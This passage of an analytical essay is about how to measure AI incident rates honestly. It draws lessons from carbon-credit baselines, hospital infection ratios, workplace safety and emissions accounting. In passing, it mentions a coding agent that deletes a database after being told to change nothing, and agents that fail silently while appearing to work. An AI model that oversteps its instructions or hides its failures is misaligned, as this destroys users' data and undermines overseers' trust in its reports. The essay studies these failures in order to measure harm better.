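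They suggest three explanations, of which only the third involves bad faith. Developers may have made honest but poor forecasts. The rules generally fixed a baseline for ten years, which discouraged updates when conditions changed. Some developers may also have inflated their baselines to sell more credits.

Verra's *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) rejects these findings. Verra runs the certification programme that approved the projects. It makes four main objections:

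- The study covered only 24 of 93 registered projects.
- It compared each project with between one and nine circular areas, often hundreds of kilometres away and sometimes in a different type of forest.
- It left out local causes of deforestation, such as farming practices and access to markets.
- It relied on global satellite data that can miss or exaggerate forest loss, whereas developers also used knowledge gathered on the ground.

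Verra also argues that researchers can choose among many possible synthetic controls, so they are as free as developers to pick a convenient answer. This is Verra's best point, because a synthetic control is still an estimate.

Later research has tested several of these objections. In *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026) combined six evaluations covering 44 projects, which used different satellite data and different ways of choosing comparison areas. According to the evaluations' average estimates, 36 projects reduced deforestation, but the 44 together had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evidence supported. The 95% interval is wide, from 5.4 to 26.5, but even the lower end is a large overstatement.

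A few very large projects account for much of this. Without the nine biggest issuers, the ratio falls to about 4. Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, had claimed too little.

Swinfield and colleagues found no sign that global satellite data missed deforestation. Inside the projects, the main dataset they used showed a higher median rate of forest loss (0.26% a year) than developers had reported (0.17%). They could not make the same check in the reference areas because developers had not published deforestation rates there.

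A nearby area can be a poor comparison. One Peruvian project used a reference area just outside its borders that loggers and farmers could reach much more easily than the project itself. The reference area was on average 13.8 hours' travel from healthcare, compared with 25.5 hours for the project, and was 78% forested, compared with 95%. Researchers used comparison areas that were scattered across Peru but closely matched the project on all the characteristics they measured.

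Swinfield and colleagues estimate how much each cause contributed to the excess in 17 projects. Poorly chosen reference areas account for about 57% and forecasting models for about 78%. The total exceeds 100% because the developers' satellite methods appear to have detected less deforestation, which partly offset the other errors. These shares are rough, but they suggest that replacing the reference areas alone would leave much of the excess.

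The researchers in this dispute are not wholly independent of one another, since Thales West led the 2020 and 2023 studies and is also an author of the 2026 one. A more favourable evaluation, *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects*, found 47% less deforestation in 40 projects than in matched areas over their first five years, but it too found that the reductions were small in absolute terms. A project can halve a low rate of deforestation and still earn far too many credits if its baseline was set at a high rate. *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* compared nine statistical methods on 36 projects and found that most of the projects had effects close to zero and that the methods ranked them in much the same order. Verra is right that methods matter for individual projects, but the overall finding that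 developers claimed too much looks solid.

It is harder to tell how much of the exaggeration was deliberate. In *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation*, West, Alford-Jones and colleagues (2025) argue that flexible rules left ample room for manipulation. They cite an examination of nine projects whose forecasting models all scored 11.7% or less, three of them below 1%, on a scale where 100% means a perfect match with past deforestation. Certifiers still accepted such models. Swinfield and colleagues add that most projects could have produced a more credible baseline by using another approved method or different settings. Developers and certifiers both earned more when projects issued more credits, and these incentives could have led to inflated baselines even if each developer sincerely believed its chosen method was the best.

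### Inflating electricity use before a reduction

The electricity industry has a clearer case of deliberately inflated baselines. In demand response, grid operators pay large customers to use less power when supply is tight. They use a customer's recent consumption to estimate how much it would normally have used, then pay for the difference between that estimate and its actual use.

Rumford Paper Company ran a mill in Maine that generated much of its own electricity. Investigators at the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission concluded that the mill had cut its own generation while the grid operator was measuring its baseline, so it bought more power than usual. It then resumed normal generation and collected payments for the apparent reduction in its purchases. In a 2013 settlement with the commission, Rumford agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return about $2.8 million.

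If such a mill normally buys 10 megawatts but buys 30 during the baseline period, it can later claim a reduction of 20 megawatts without saving any power. The inflated baseline could also last for months, because the programme excluded days on which the grid operator accepted a customer's offer. As long as the customer's offers kept being accepted, its baseline stayed the same.

An AI company could inflate its baseline incident rate by loosening a filter for a month before it measures the effect of a new safeguard. An auditor could detect this by checking the company's records of its filter settings, or by comparing the baseline month with several earlier ones.

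### When success makes the next target harder

A baseline that updates too readily creates the opposite problem. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, runs a Shared Savings Program in which groups of doctors and hospitals keep part of the savings if their patients cost less than a benchmark. Medicare bases the benchmark largely on what each group's patients cost in the three years before its contract. When the contract ends, Medicare sets a new benchmark from more recent years, so the savings the group has just made lower its next benchmark, which economists call a ratchet effect.

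Suppose a group's benchmark is $10,000 per patient, costs are otherwise stable, and it spends $9,500 in each year of a three-year contract. If it keeps half of the savings, it earns $250 per patient each year. In the next contract, the benchmark is $9,500. The group now earns nothing for staying at $9,500, although its patients still cost 5% less than they used to. To earn another $250, it has to cut spending to $9,000. It could also save less during the first contract to keep the next benchmark high.

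Medicare has tried to reduce this effect by including regional spending in the benchmark, so that the benchmark depends less on a group's own past spending. For contracts starting in 2024 or later, Medicare can also add back up to half of a group's earlier savings, subject to a cap. In this example, that could raise the new benchmark to $9,750, and a group whose spending stayed at $9,500 would still earn $125 per patient.

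An AI company that always compares itself with the previous year faces the same ratchet. If it halves its incident rate in the first year and keeps it there, it reports a 50% reduction in the first year and none in the second, although it is still preventing just as much harm. Insurers' yearly updates to expected losses have a similar effect when a whole industry improves. Resetting the baseline makes sense for judging recent progress, but a company also needs to keep the original baseline to show its total reduction.

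### Which remedies worked

*Baselines set by outsiders* have fixed part of the problem with forest credits. Newer rules base the baseline on average deforestation across a region over five or six years instead of on the developer's reference area, and independent data providers do the analysis. Swinfield and colleagues consider this a substantial improvement, because the providers don't earn more when the baseline is higher.

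A baseline set by an outsider can still be badly wrong. Swinfield and colleagues report that actual deforestation in regions without projects has differed from such predictions by as much as 100%. If regions join at random, these errors should roughly cancel out across many regions. But if a region joins when its officials expect deforestation to fall anyway, it will earn credits for the expected fall. A voluntary scheme for reporting AI incidents could have the same problem if companies joined just after a bad year.

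Fixing baselines in advance has a poor record on its own. Developers set their forecasts before the results were known, and the rules then kept those forecasts unchanged for ten years. This stopped developers from changing the baseline after seeing the outcome, but it also preserved every error in the original forecast. Rumford's baseline was inflated before the payments began, so keeping it fixed only prolonged the overpayment. Fixing the method in advance (which comparison group, which definition and which period) and calculating the number later is more useful.

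Baselines recalculated afterwards from comparison groups have the strongest evidence behind them. These methods proved reliable in tests on simulated landscapes with a known amount of deforestation. They also account for events that affect everyone, such as a change in government policy. Certifiers have begun to use them for tree planting and for better management of working forests.

Baselines based on comparison areas are not yet standard for projects that prevent deforestation, probably because developers can't predict how many credits they will earn and because the new calculations would expose excess credits issued in the past. West and colleagues also warn that someone could deliberately damage a comparison forest to make a project look better. Verra's objection about analysts' choices applies here as well, so the method should be fixed beforehand and applied by someone without a stake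 in the result.

OpenAI's practice of running old and new models on the same conversations is the nearest equivalent in AI. The comparison uses recent traffic, so it needs no forecast of how people will use the product. But OpenAI chooses the traffic, the graders and the earlier model. It also changed its simulation method so much between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened after release.

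## Whether average rates say anything about rare, severe harm

Even with an honest baseline, an incident rate can hide the harm that matters most. It counts an invented refund policy and a death as one incident each, so it mostly reflects frequent problems. One argument for accepting this is that the size of any one loss is mostly luck, which is why NCCI's formula gives it little weight. The opposing argument is that a few terrible events account for most of the total harm, so a falling rate is a poor guide to whether AI is getting safer.

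Here is an invented case with one common kind of incident and one possible disaster.

| | Expected loss in year one | Expected loss in year two |
|---|---|---|
| Common incidents | 1,000 × $10,000 = $10 million | 500 × $10,000 = $5 million |
| Rare disaster | 1% × $1 billion = $10 million | 2% × $1 billion = $20 million |

Incidents fall by half, but the expected loss rises by 25%, from $20 million to $25 million. The expected loss would rise by the same amount if the disaster's probability stayed at 1% and its cost doubled. The disaster has a 97% chance of happening in neither year, in which case recorded losses also fall by half and the company cannot tell from its records that its risk went up.

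### What a clean record can show

If an event has not happened in n units of exposure, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. At a true rate of 3/n, the expected number of events is three, and the chance of seeing none is about 5%. At a higher rate, that chance would be even smaller. The rule assumes that events are independent and that the rate stays constant.

Kalra and Paddock applied this to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives 275 million miles, so driverless cars would have to go that far without a death to show that they are at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

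Estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving. If self-driving cars are really 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating this with 95% confidence. The same demonstration for reported injuries takes 161 million miles, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths.

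When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, had reached 271 million by June 2026, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that it added 50 million of those in three months. The total is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND report, but Waymo's record includes a death. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. Waymo's own comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, so this death is included here. With one death, the upper bound is about 4.7/n, and the distance needed rises to 435 million miles.

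Waymo could drive that far by mid-2027 at its current pace, whereas 11 billion miles would take over 50 years. The distance needed depends heavily on the size of the improvement. If driverless cars halve the death rate, the same formula gives 1.1 billion miles, or about four more years.

A record with no AI catastrophes is weak evidence that the risk is low. If AI has caused no disaster costing over $50 billion in the four years since ChatGPT's release, the upper bound on the rate is still 0.75 a year, or three such disasters every four years. Counting conversations instead of years doesn't lower this bound. If people held a trillion conversations in that time, the bound would be only 3 disasters per trillion conversations, but at a quarter of a trillion conversations a year, that is still 0.75 disasters a year.

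### How many incidents it takes to detect a fall

Comparing two periods is even harder, because chance affects both counts. The next table shows how many incidents a company would need for an 80% chance of detecting a real reduction at the usual 5% significance level, with equal exposure before and after.

| True reduction | Incidents before | Incidents after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46 | 23 |
| 20% | 352 | 282 |
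| 10% | 1,490 | 1,341 |

These figures come from a standard approximation for independent events:

**incidents needed before = 3.92 ÷ (1 − √(1 − reduction))²**

A rougher calculation confirms them. The difference between two counts varies by chance with a standard deviation of about the square root of their sum. For 46 and 23, that is √69, or 8.3, and the expected difference of 23 is 2.8 times as large. The test requires a multiple of 2.8, which is the sum of 1.96 for significance at 5% and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For 1,490 and 1,341, the difference of 149 is also 2.8 times the standard deviation of 53.

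A company with five severe incidents a year would need about nine years of data both before and after a change to detect that its rate had halved, and it would have replaced its models many times by then. In the opening example, detecting that the disaster's annual probability had doubled from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 years of data at each level.

Kalra and Paddock need only about 99 deaths for their 20% case because they treat the human death rate as known and test only for an improvement. They acknowledge that this is optimistic. One year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying rate, and that rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

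### Whether the worst AI losses are growing

Trout and colleagues found that incidents were growing more slowly than use, but they also argue that the worst incidents are getting worse. Their example from 2022 is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025, the solar company Wolf River Electric was suing Google over false statements in AI search results, which allegedly cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have since brought a growing number of wrongful death suits, and Trout and colleagues expect that each could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

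This list is weak evidence that AI incidents have become more severe on average. It consists of hand-picked cases, several of them unproven claims. The worst loss also tends to be larger when there are more losses. If 100 incidents happen in one period and 400 in the next, with the same distribution of severity, there is an 80% chance that the most severe of the 500 falls in the second period.

Their argument from capabilities is more persuasive. A chatbot can only give bad advice, while an agent can move money or delete a database. They also point to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. This is evidence about what could happen rather than about losses so far, but for events this rare there may be no other evidence before one happens.

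A second concern is that many companies could suffer losses at the same time. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 losses a year, and between 4 and 17 in more than 95% of years. If the companies all use the same model and the only danger is a fault that hits them all at once, the insurer has a 99% chance of no losses in a year and a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. Each company's average loss rate is 1% in both cases.

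Correlation also makes the sample sizes above unreliable, because they assume independent incidents. If one faulty update causes 46 incidents, they are closer to one observation than to 46. A company that fixes the update and sees no more such incidents has learned that the fix worked, but very little about how often its updates go wrong.

Trout and colleagues give several reasons why a shared fault might not spread so far. Each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. Providers patch flaws quickly, and attacks that could disable agents everywhere have appeared only as demonstrations. But a backup helps most when a model goes offline and everyone notices. Trout and colleagues also warn that agents often fail silently, producing plausible but wrong results, and a company has no reason to switch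 from a model that seems to be working.

Companies would still share other weaknesses even if they used a wider range of model providers. Three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing services that agents run on, and a single court ruling could make thousands of companies liable for the same practice. Agents from different companies could also trigger harmful reactions in each other, much as trading algorithms have caused sudden market crashes.

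### Weighting incidents by severity

One response is to count serious incidents more heavily. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) rates the severity of each entry in the AI Incident Database. *Harm Taxonomy* describes the scale, which has five levels, from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic", and covers 13 types of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and psychological harm. A language model assigns the ratings, and MIT says they match the consensus of human experts about as closely as two experts' ratings match each other.

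Severity ratings let an analyst track severe incidents separately, which is better than a single total. Combining the levels into one score is riskier, because the scale gives their order but not how much worse one is than another. If minor incidents fall from 100 to 50 while severe ones rise from 10 to 12, the combined score falls unless the analyst counts each severe incident as at least 25 times as bad as a minor one.

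| Weight on a severe incident | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a simple count) | 110 | 62 | −44% |
| 10 | 200 | 170 | −15% |
| 100 | 1,100 | 1,250 | +14% |

The choice of weights determines whether measured harm fell or rose. Weighting by money avoids an arbitrary scale but requires putting a price on deaths and violations of rights.

Besides the database's reporting bias, MIT notes that one incident can appear under several types of harm, so adding up the categories counts it more than once. It also notes that the scale misses harm that accumulates across many events, such as job losses.

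The scale's biggest limitation for rare disasters is that it measures only harm that occurred. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated, so a failure that nearly killed a thousand people could get the same rating for physical harm as one that could never have hurt anyone.

### Whether minor injuries predict deaths

The rate of common incidents could still indicate changes in severe harm if the two rose and fell together. Workplace safety researchers have long tested this idea. In the 1930s, Herbert Heinrich analysed about 50,000 incidents and concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 near misses. Safety managers came to believe that preventing small accidents would prevent deaths. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, explain that nobody can check the ratio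 because Heinrich's data are no longer available, and that critics doubt whether minor and major accidents have the same causes.

*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) tested the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the most common measure of workplace safety in the United States. TRIR is the number of work injuries and illnesses needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked (about 100 full-time workers for a year), and it counts a cut that needs four stitches the same as a death.

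Using 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies, they found no discernible association between this rate and deaths. They also describe the rate as 96–98% random, meaning that their best model predicted the observed rate in only 2–4% of trials. Past rates predicted later ones reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data. Small counts explain much of this. A company with one injury in 200,000 hours has a rate of 1.0, with a 95% interval of 0.18 to 5.66.

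The study reports an implausible 3.26 trillion hours of work, which over 15 years would require about 109 million full-time workers at ten companies. If the true figure is 3.26 billion, the workforce is a more plausible 109,000. At a typical US construction death rate of roughly 10 per 100,000 workers a year, that implies about 160 deaths over the 15 years, or about one per company per year. With so few deaths, the study could easily have missed a moderate association.

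*Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) provides a larger test. It followed 27,466 US mines from 2000 to 2012, which had 668 fatal accidents in that period, and estimated how each additional incident at a mine changed its probability of a fatal accident the next year. Large mines have more incidents of every kind, so the last column, which adjusts for hours worked, is the fairer test.

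| One more of these in a year | Probability of a fatal accident next year | Adjusted for hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | × 6.63 | × 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | × 1.10 | × 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | × 1.19 | × 1.01 (not significant) |
| Near miss | × 1.08 | × 1.02 |

After the adjustment, ordinary injuries barely predicted deaths, which agrees with Hallowell and colleagues. Disabling injuries and near misses still predicted deaths, and so did a measure weighted by severity. Mines that lost more than 100 working days to injuries were 2.69 times as likely to have a fatal accident the next year as mines that lost none.

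The causes of the accidents help explain this. Handling materials and using hand tools caused 56% of the ordinary reportable injuries, while haulage equipment and other machinery caused 48% of the deaths. A mine could therefore prevent hundreds of hand-tool injuries without making its vehicles any safer.

The near-miss result needs some caution because mines had to report only certain dangerous events. Roof falls made up 73% of the near misses but caused 9% of deaths. Roof falls may indicate that a mine is underground, and underground mines could be more dangerous for other reasons. The study adjusted for hours worked but not for type of mine. It therefore shows that near misses can help identify dangerous sites, but it is weaker evidence that a mine with fewer near misses than last year has become safer.

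Tracking minor AI incidents is therefore most useful for predicting severe harm when both would involve the same kind of failure. A coding agent that deletes a test database after being told to change nothing has failed in the same way as one that might later delete a hospital's records. But when a chatbot invents a refund policy, that is very little evidence about whether the same model would help someone make a biological weapon.

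### Near misses as a substitute

Near misses are useful mainly because there are more of them than severe incidents. A company that needs 46 events to detect a halving of the rate can collect them 100 times faster if it has 100 relevant near misses for every severe incident. It can also investigate each near miss before anybody gets hurt.

But the number of near misses depends both on how often the system does something dangerous and on how well the safeguards work. If an agent attempts 1,000 dangerous actions a year, safeguards that stop 900 of them produce 900 near misses, while better safeguards that stop 990 produce 990, even though the agent behaves the same way in both cases.

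| Share that safeguards stop | Near misses | Harmful incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 100 |
| 99% | 990 | 10 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 |

Raising the share of dangerous actions that safeguards stop from 90% to 99% cuts harm by 90% and increases near misses by 10%. Lowering it from 90% to 50% cuts near misses by 44% and multiplies harm by five. A company aiming to reduce near misses could therefore do so by weakening its safeguards. The more useful figures are the total number of dangerous actions, stopped or not, and the share that got through.

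Near misses are also easy to keep quiet, because there is no victim to complain. Trout and colleagues favour anonymous reporting like that in aviation, but doubt that developers will voluntarily share near misses that could damage their reputations. They expect governments will have to require some disclosure.

### Pre-release tests as a substitute

Tests can create dangerous situations on demand, so nobody has to wait for them to arise. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulations, accelerated testing and staged scenarios for this reason. The difficulty is that a test measures only the middle term of this product:

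**severe incidents = dangerous situations × failure rate × chance that a failure becomes severe**

Suppose a model refuses all of 1,000 test requests for help with a weapon. By the rule for zero events, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, so if people make a million such requests a year, up to 3,000 could succeed. If 1 in 10,000 of those leads to an attack, that is 0.3 attacks a year, but if 1 in 10 million does, it is 0.0003. No test of the model can determine which figure is closer to the truth. Simulated deployments like OpenAI's don't help, because a sample of ordinary traffic will contain few or no attempts to build a weapon.

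Tests are better at comparing two models, because the number of dangerous situations and the chance that a failure is severe cancel out if they are the same for both. But the chance of a severe outcome may rise, because a more capable model can give more useful help when it does fail. If the failure rate halves but each failure becomes three times as likely to end in disaster, the expected number of disasters rises by 50%. Trout and colleagues cite research finding that AI capabilities are improving faster than reliability, which makes this a realistic worry.

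Kalra and Paddock conclude that some uncertainty will remain no matter how much developers test. They suggest running pilot studies and writing rules that regulators can revise as evidence comes in. A pilot limits the damage while people learn how a system behaves. Anthropic similarly restricted access to Mythos Preview at first so that defenders could fix vulnerable software before more people could use the model to attack it.

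## An accounting method for AI incident rates

Records of common incidents reveal little about rare disasters, but they can still show whether the common incidents are becoming less frequent. A company with hundreds of incidents a year can publish a rate that outsiders can check, as long as it also publishes the figures behind it. A meaningful statement would include nine things:

1. *A case definition* that stays the same from year to year and says whether near misses count.
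2. *Exposure* in a stated unit, such as completed tasks.
3. *A reporting share* that someone outside the company has audited.
4. *A baseline* whose period and formula the company chose before it saw the results.
5. *Restatement rules* that say when the company will recalculate earlier figures.
6. *Severity bands*, so that a fall in minor incidents can't hide a rise in serious ones.
7. *Intervals* that show how much of a change could be chance.
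8. *Total harm* beside the rate.
9. *A comparison group* for any claim that a safeguard caused the change.

Hospital infection reporting already uses case definitions, exposure, preset baselines and intervals. The restatement rules come from greenhouse gas accounting. The other items, and requiring all nine together, are a new synthesis that no AI company or regulator seems to have adopted.

Public AI incident records fall far short of this standard. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, another public collection. The two shared only six data fields, and neither had enough information to judge how severe most incidents were.

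### Hospital infections

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks infections that patients catch in hospital, for example from a catheter or during surgery. Its main measure is the standardised infection ratio:

**standardised infection ratio = observed infections ÷ predicted infections**

The predicted number is how many infections the hospital would have had if it had matched national rates in a baseline year. A ratio of 0.8 means 20% fewer infections than predicted.

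CDC used to publish plain rates, such as infections per day that patients spent with a catheter. CDC's *The NHSN Standardized Infection Ratio (SIR)* (2019) explains that plain rates can't reflect differences in risk between hospitals' patients. CDC therefore fits a statistical model to national data and uses it to estimate each patient's risk. For hysterectomies, the model uses age, weight, diabetes, general physical condition and whether the hospital specialises in cancer. In CDC's example, a 32-year-old with diabetes at a cancer hospital has a 2.0% risk of infection. Adding up the risks of 100 varied patients gives 6.75 predicted infections. If 8 of them become infected, the ratio of actual to predicted infections is 1.19.

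An AI company could do the same with tasks. Suppose its agents cause 0.1 incidents per million tasks when they can only read files, and 2 per million when they can delete them. With 900 million read-only tasks and 100 million riskier ones, the predicted number of incidents is 290. The next year, customers trust the agents more and the mix shifts to 800 million and 200 million, which raises the predicted number to 480. If actual incidents rise from 290 to 360, the plain rate goes up by 24%, but the ratio of actual to predicted incidents falls from 1 to 0.75 because the agents have become safer at comparable work.

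CDC updates the baseline every several years because medical practice and tests change. On the 2015 baseline, the national ratio for *C. difficile*, a gut infection, fell from 0.92 in 2016 to 0.48 in 2022. CDC then built a new baseline from 2022 data, which resets the average hospital's ratio to about 1, so the new series does not show the earlier progress. CDC therefore keeps both series available. Its *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the 2022 HAI Rebaseline Project* (2023) warns hospitals not to compare ratios from different baselines.

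Sapiano and Donnelly (2024), in *How Will My SIRs Change*, illustrate the danger of switching baselines with a fictitious hospital that had 13 infections after 133 colon operations. The 2015 model predicts 5.4 infections, for a ratio of 2.4, and the 2022 model predicts 6.9, for a ratio of 1.9. An administrator who switched baselines between reports could report a 22% improvement without preventing any infections. Hospitals' rankings hardly change, though. Across six types of infection, the correlation between rankings on the two baselines ranged from 0.95 to 0.98.

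CDC also postponed its baseline update during the pandemic, when infections rose nationally, to avoid basing it on a bad year. It used 2022, when most types of infection had returned to earlier levels or fallen below them.

### Criticisms of the hospital ratio

Many hospitals have too few infections for the ratio to be reliable. CDC doesn't calculate one when the predicted number is below 1, but that threshold looks far too low for ranking hospitals. Medicare cuts payments by 1% for the quarter of hospitals that score worst on a set of measures, several of which use this ratio. *The impact of surgical volume on hospital ranking* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2023) used simulations based on colon surgery at 149 hospitals to test how well the ratio identifies the worst quarter. Of the 134 hospitals with at least one predicted infection, only 4 had an 80% chance of being ranked in the worst quarter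 if they truly belonged there. A hospital needed about 25 predicted infections to have that chance. Because Medicare combines several measures, its penalties should be somewhat more reliable than this one ratio.

Other critics doubt that hospitals need the adjustment. *Assessing the Necessity of the Standardized Infection Ratio* (Saman and Kavanagh, 2013) found 19 hospitals, including some university and inner-city hospitals, with zero to three bloodstream infections from central lines (catheters in large veins) in 9,000 to more than 22,000 days of use. If hospitals with high-risk patients can get close to zero, a high predicted number may excuse preventable infections. A high predicted number of AI incidents could likewise excuse preventable ones.

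The criticism most relevant to AI companies is about the observed number, because hospitals count their own infections and lose money if the count is too high. HHS Office of Inspector General's *CMS Validated Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program Data* (2017) describes three suspect practices that hospital staff had raised with federal agencies. Each has a plausible AI equivalent.

| Hospital practice | How it lowers the count | AI equivalent |
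|---|---|---|
| Testing patients who have no symptoms, often on arrival | The hospital can claim that a later infection was already there | Attributing harm to a problem the user already had |
| Not testing patients who have symptoms | Nobody confirms the infection | Not searching the logs |
| Managers overruling the staff who report infections | Reportable infections disappear from the data | Executives reclassifying incidents as user error |

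The agencies did not say that these practices were widespread. Medicare audits a random sample of 400 hospitals a year and can also audit up to 200 others that it has reason to check. Almost 99% of the hospitals it reviewed for 2016 payments passed, and six failed.

That pass rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the auditors find possible infections by reading laboratory results and so can't find an infection that nobody tested for. They also check the infection count but not the number of days patients spent with a catheter. A hospital that overstated those days by 25% would lower its ratio by 20%, and the auditors would not notice. The inspector general complained that Medicare had not selected any hospitals for audit on the basis of strange patterns in their data.

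Staff also make honest mistakes. Barahmani, Parriott and colleagues (2022), in *Findings from healthcare-associated infections data validation attestation in California general acute-care hospitals*, gave 345 hospitals three hypothetical cases to classify, and only half got all three right. *A comparison of National Healthcare Safety Network surveillance definitions to physician review* found 14% false negatives and 9% false positives in central-line infections. False negatives and false positives partly cancel in a total, but the remaining error may vary from year to year.

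Schrank and Madaline (2025), in *Hospital onset bacteremia and fungemia should be a pay-for performance measure*, debate whether Medicare should link payments to a broader measure covering nearly all bloodstream infections that begin in hospital. Computers could count these from test results, which would leave less room for judgement. But hospitals could still lower the count by ordering fewer blood tests. Schrank and Madaline therefore recommend that hospitals report the number of blood tests they do as well as the number of infections. An AI company could publish how many conversations its reviewers examined, so readers can see whether reported incidents fell because reviewers examined fewer conversations.

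### Restating the past

When CDC changes its methods, it starts a new series and keeps the old one. Companies that report greenhouse gas emissions recalculate the old figures instead. Many follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's Corporate Standard, which requires them to compare each year's emissions with those of a base year. According to Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *Key requirements of the GHG Protocol Corporate Standard* (2025), a company must choose a base year with verifiable data, explain its choice, and write a policy on when it will recalculate that year's emissions.

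A company usually recalculates its base-year emissions when it has bought or sold part of its business, changed its methods or found a significant error. It does not recalculate for ordinary growth, which is a real change in emissions. If a company that emits 100,000 tonnes sells a cement plant that emits 30,000, its own emissions fall by 30%, but the plant still pollutes under its new owner. The company therefore removes the plant from its base year too, and reports no reduction.

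AI companies need the same rule. Suppose a company has 100 incidents in 100 million tasks, and 40 of them come from a coding agent that performs only 10 million tasks. If the company sells the agent, its rate falls by a third, from 1 to 0.67 per million, without making anyone safer. If it also removes the agent from the baseline, the baseline rate becomes 0.67 too, and the company reports no reduction.

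A company could still cheat by recalculating only when it benefits. Open Risk Manual's *Base Year GHG Emissions* notes that companies have to apply their recalculation policy to increases and decreases alike. The standard doesn't say how large a change must be to require recalculation, but some programmes set their own threshold. The California Climate Action Registry used 10% of base-year emissions and added up small changes over time. Cumulative thresholds matter for AI incidents because definitions can drift. Five revisions that each remove 3% of incidents would together lower the count by 14%, although none would reach a 10% threshold alone.

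The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is now revising these rules. GHG Protocol's *Consolidated Standard Development Plan* (2026) describes a third version of the standard, which it expects to release in parts. The working group's members disagree about how strict it should be. In 2025, GHG Protocol (2025) recorded majority support for requiring a threshold but a split over whether it had to be a number. Preliminary polls in GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Subgroup 1, Meeting #12* (2026) show firmer support:

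| Proposal | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Require a base year that represents typical conditions | 43 of 50 | 5 |
| Let companies use an average of several years instead | 46 of 51 | 2 |
| Require a numerical threshold for recalculating | 36 of 51 | 11 |
| Recommend a specific number for that threshold | 38 of 50 | 6 |
| Recommend publishing the original figures too | 31 of 50 | 15 |

Some members objected that a set threshold would encourage box-ticking and relieve managers of the duty to think about what matters. Others said that "typical" conditions are hard to define and that two sets of figures could confuse readers.

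For AI incidents, the case for a numerical threshold and for publishing both sets of figures seems stronger. A company that sets the threshold in advance can't decide, after seeing its results, that an awkward change is too small to count. And if a company reports 100 incidents for one year, later restates that figure as 140, and then reports 100 for the following year, readers should be able to see that the 29% reduction depends on the restatement.

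An AI company can't look for old incidents with a new detector unless it kept the logs. This problem is less severe for emissions, because a factory can often recalculate its old emissions from fuel bills.

### A worked incident statement

A hypothetical company runs AI agents that do office work. It counts an incident whenever an agent causes a financial loss or deletes data that the customer can't recover. It set year one as its baseline before year two began. Each year, outside auditors plant 200 simulated incidents in the logs to estimate how many real ones the company misses. The company's reviewers found 100 of the simulated incidents in year one and, with better tools, 150 in year two.

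| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 120 | 150 | +25% |
| Tasks | 600 million | 1,500 million | +150% |
| Recorded incidents per million tasks | 0.20 | 0.10 | −50% |
| Share of incidents detected | 50% | 75% | × 1.5 |
| Estimated incidents | 240 | 200 | −17% |
| Estimated incidents per million tasks | 0.40 | 0.133 | −67% |

Recorded incidents rose only because the company found a larger share of its incidents in year two. Corrected for this, the incident rate fell by two-thirds and the total number of incidents by a sixth.

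Allowing for chance in both the incidents and the audit, the 95% interval for the corrected fall in the rate is 56% to 75%. For corrected total harm, the interval runs from a 38% fall to an 11% rise. The company can therefore be confident that the risk per task fell, but not that fewer customers suffered losses.

The results also depend on the planted incidents being as hard to find as real ones. If the company really detected only half of its incidents in year two, it had 300. The rate would then have fallen by 50%, and total harm would have risen by 25%. Assuming the year-one figure is right, total harm fell only if the true detection share in year two was above 62.5%.

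The company can also check the trend by running its year-two detection tools on the year-one logs. If these tools find 75% of incidents in either year, they will find 180 in year one instead of the original 120. The restated rate is 0.30 per million, and the fall to 0.10 is again 67%. This method works without knowing the detection share, as long as the share is the same for both years' logs. It also requires keeping nearly all the logs, because a random 1% of the year-one tasks would contain only two or three incidents.

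The statement needs separate lines for incidents of different severity. Suppose 12 of the 240 estimated incidents in year one were serious, and 15 of the 200 in year two. Serious incidents per task halved, but their number rose by a quarter. With so few cases, chance could easily explain the rise, so the company should report it without claiming a trend.

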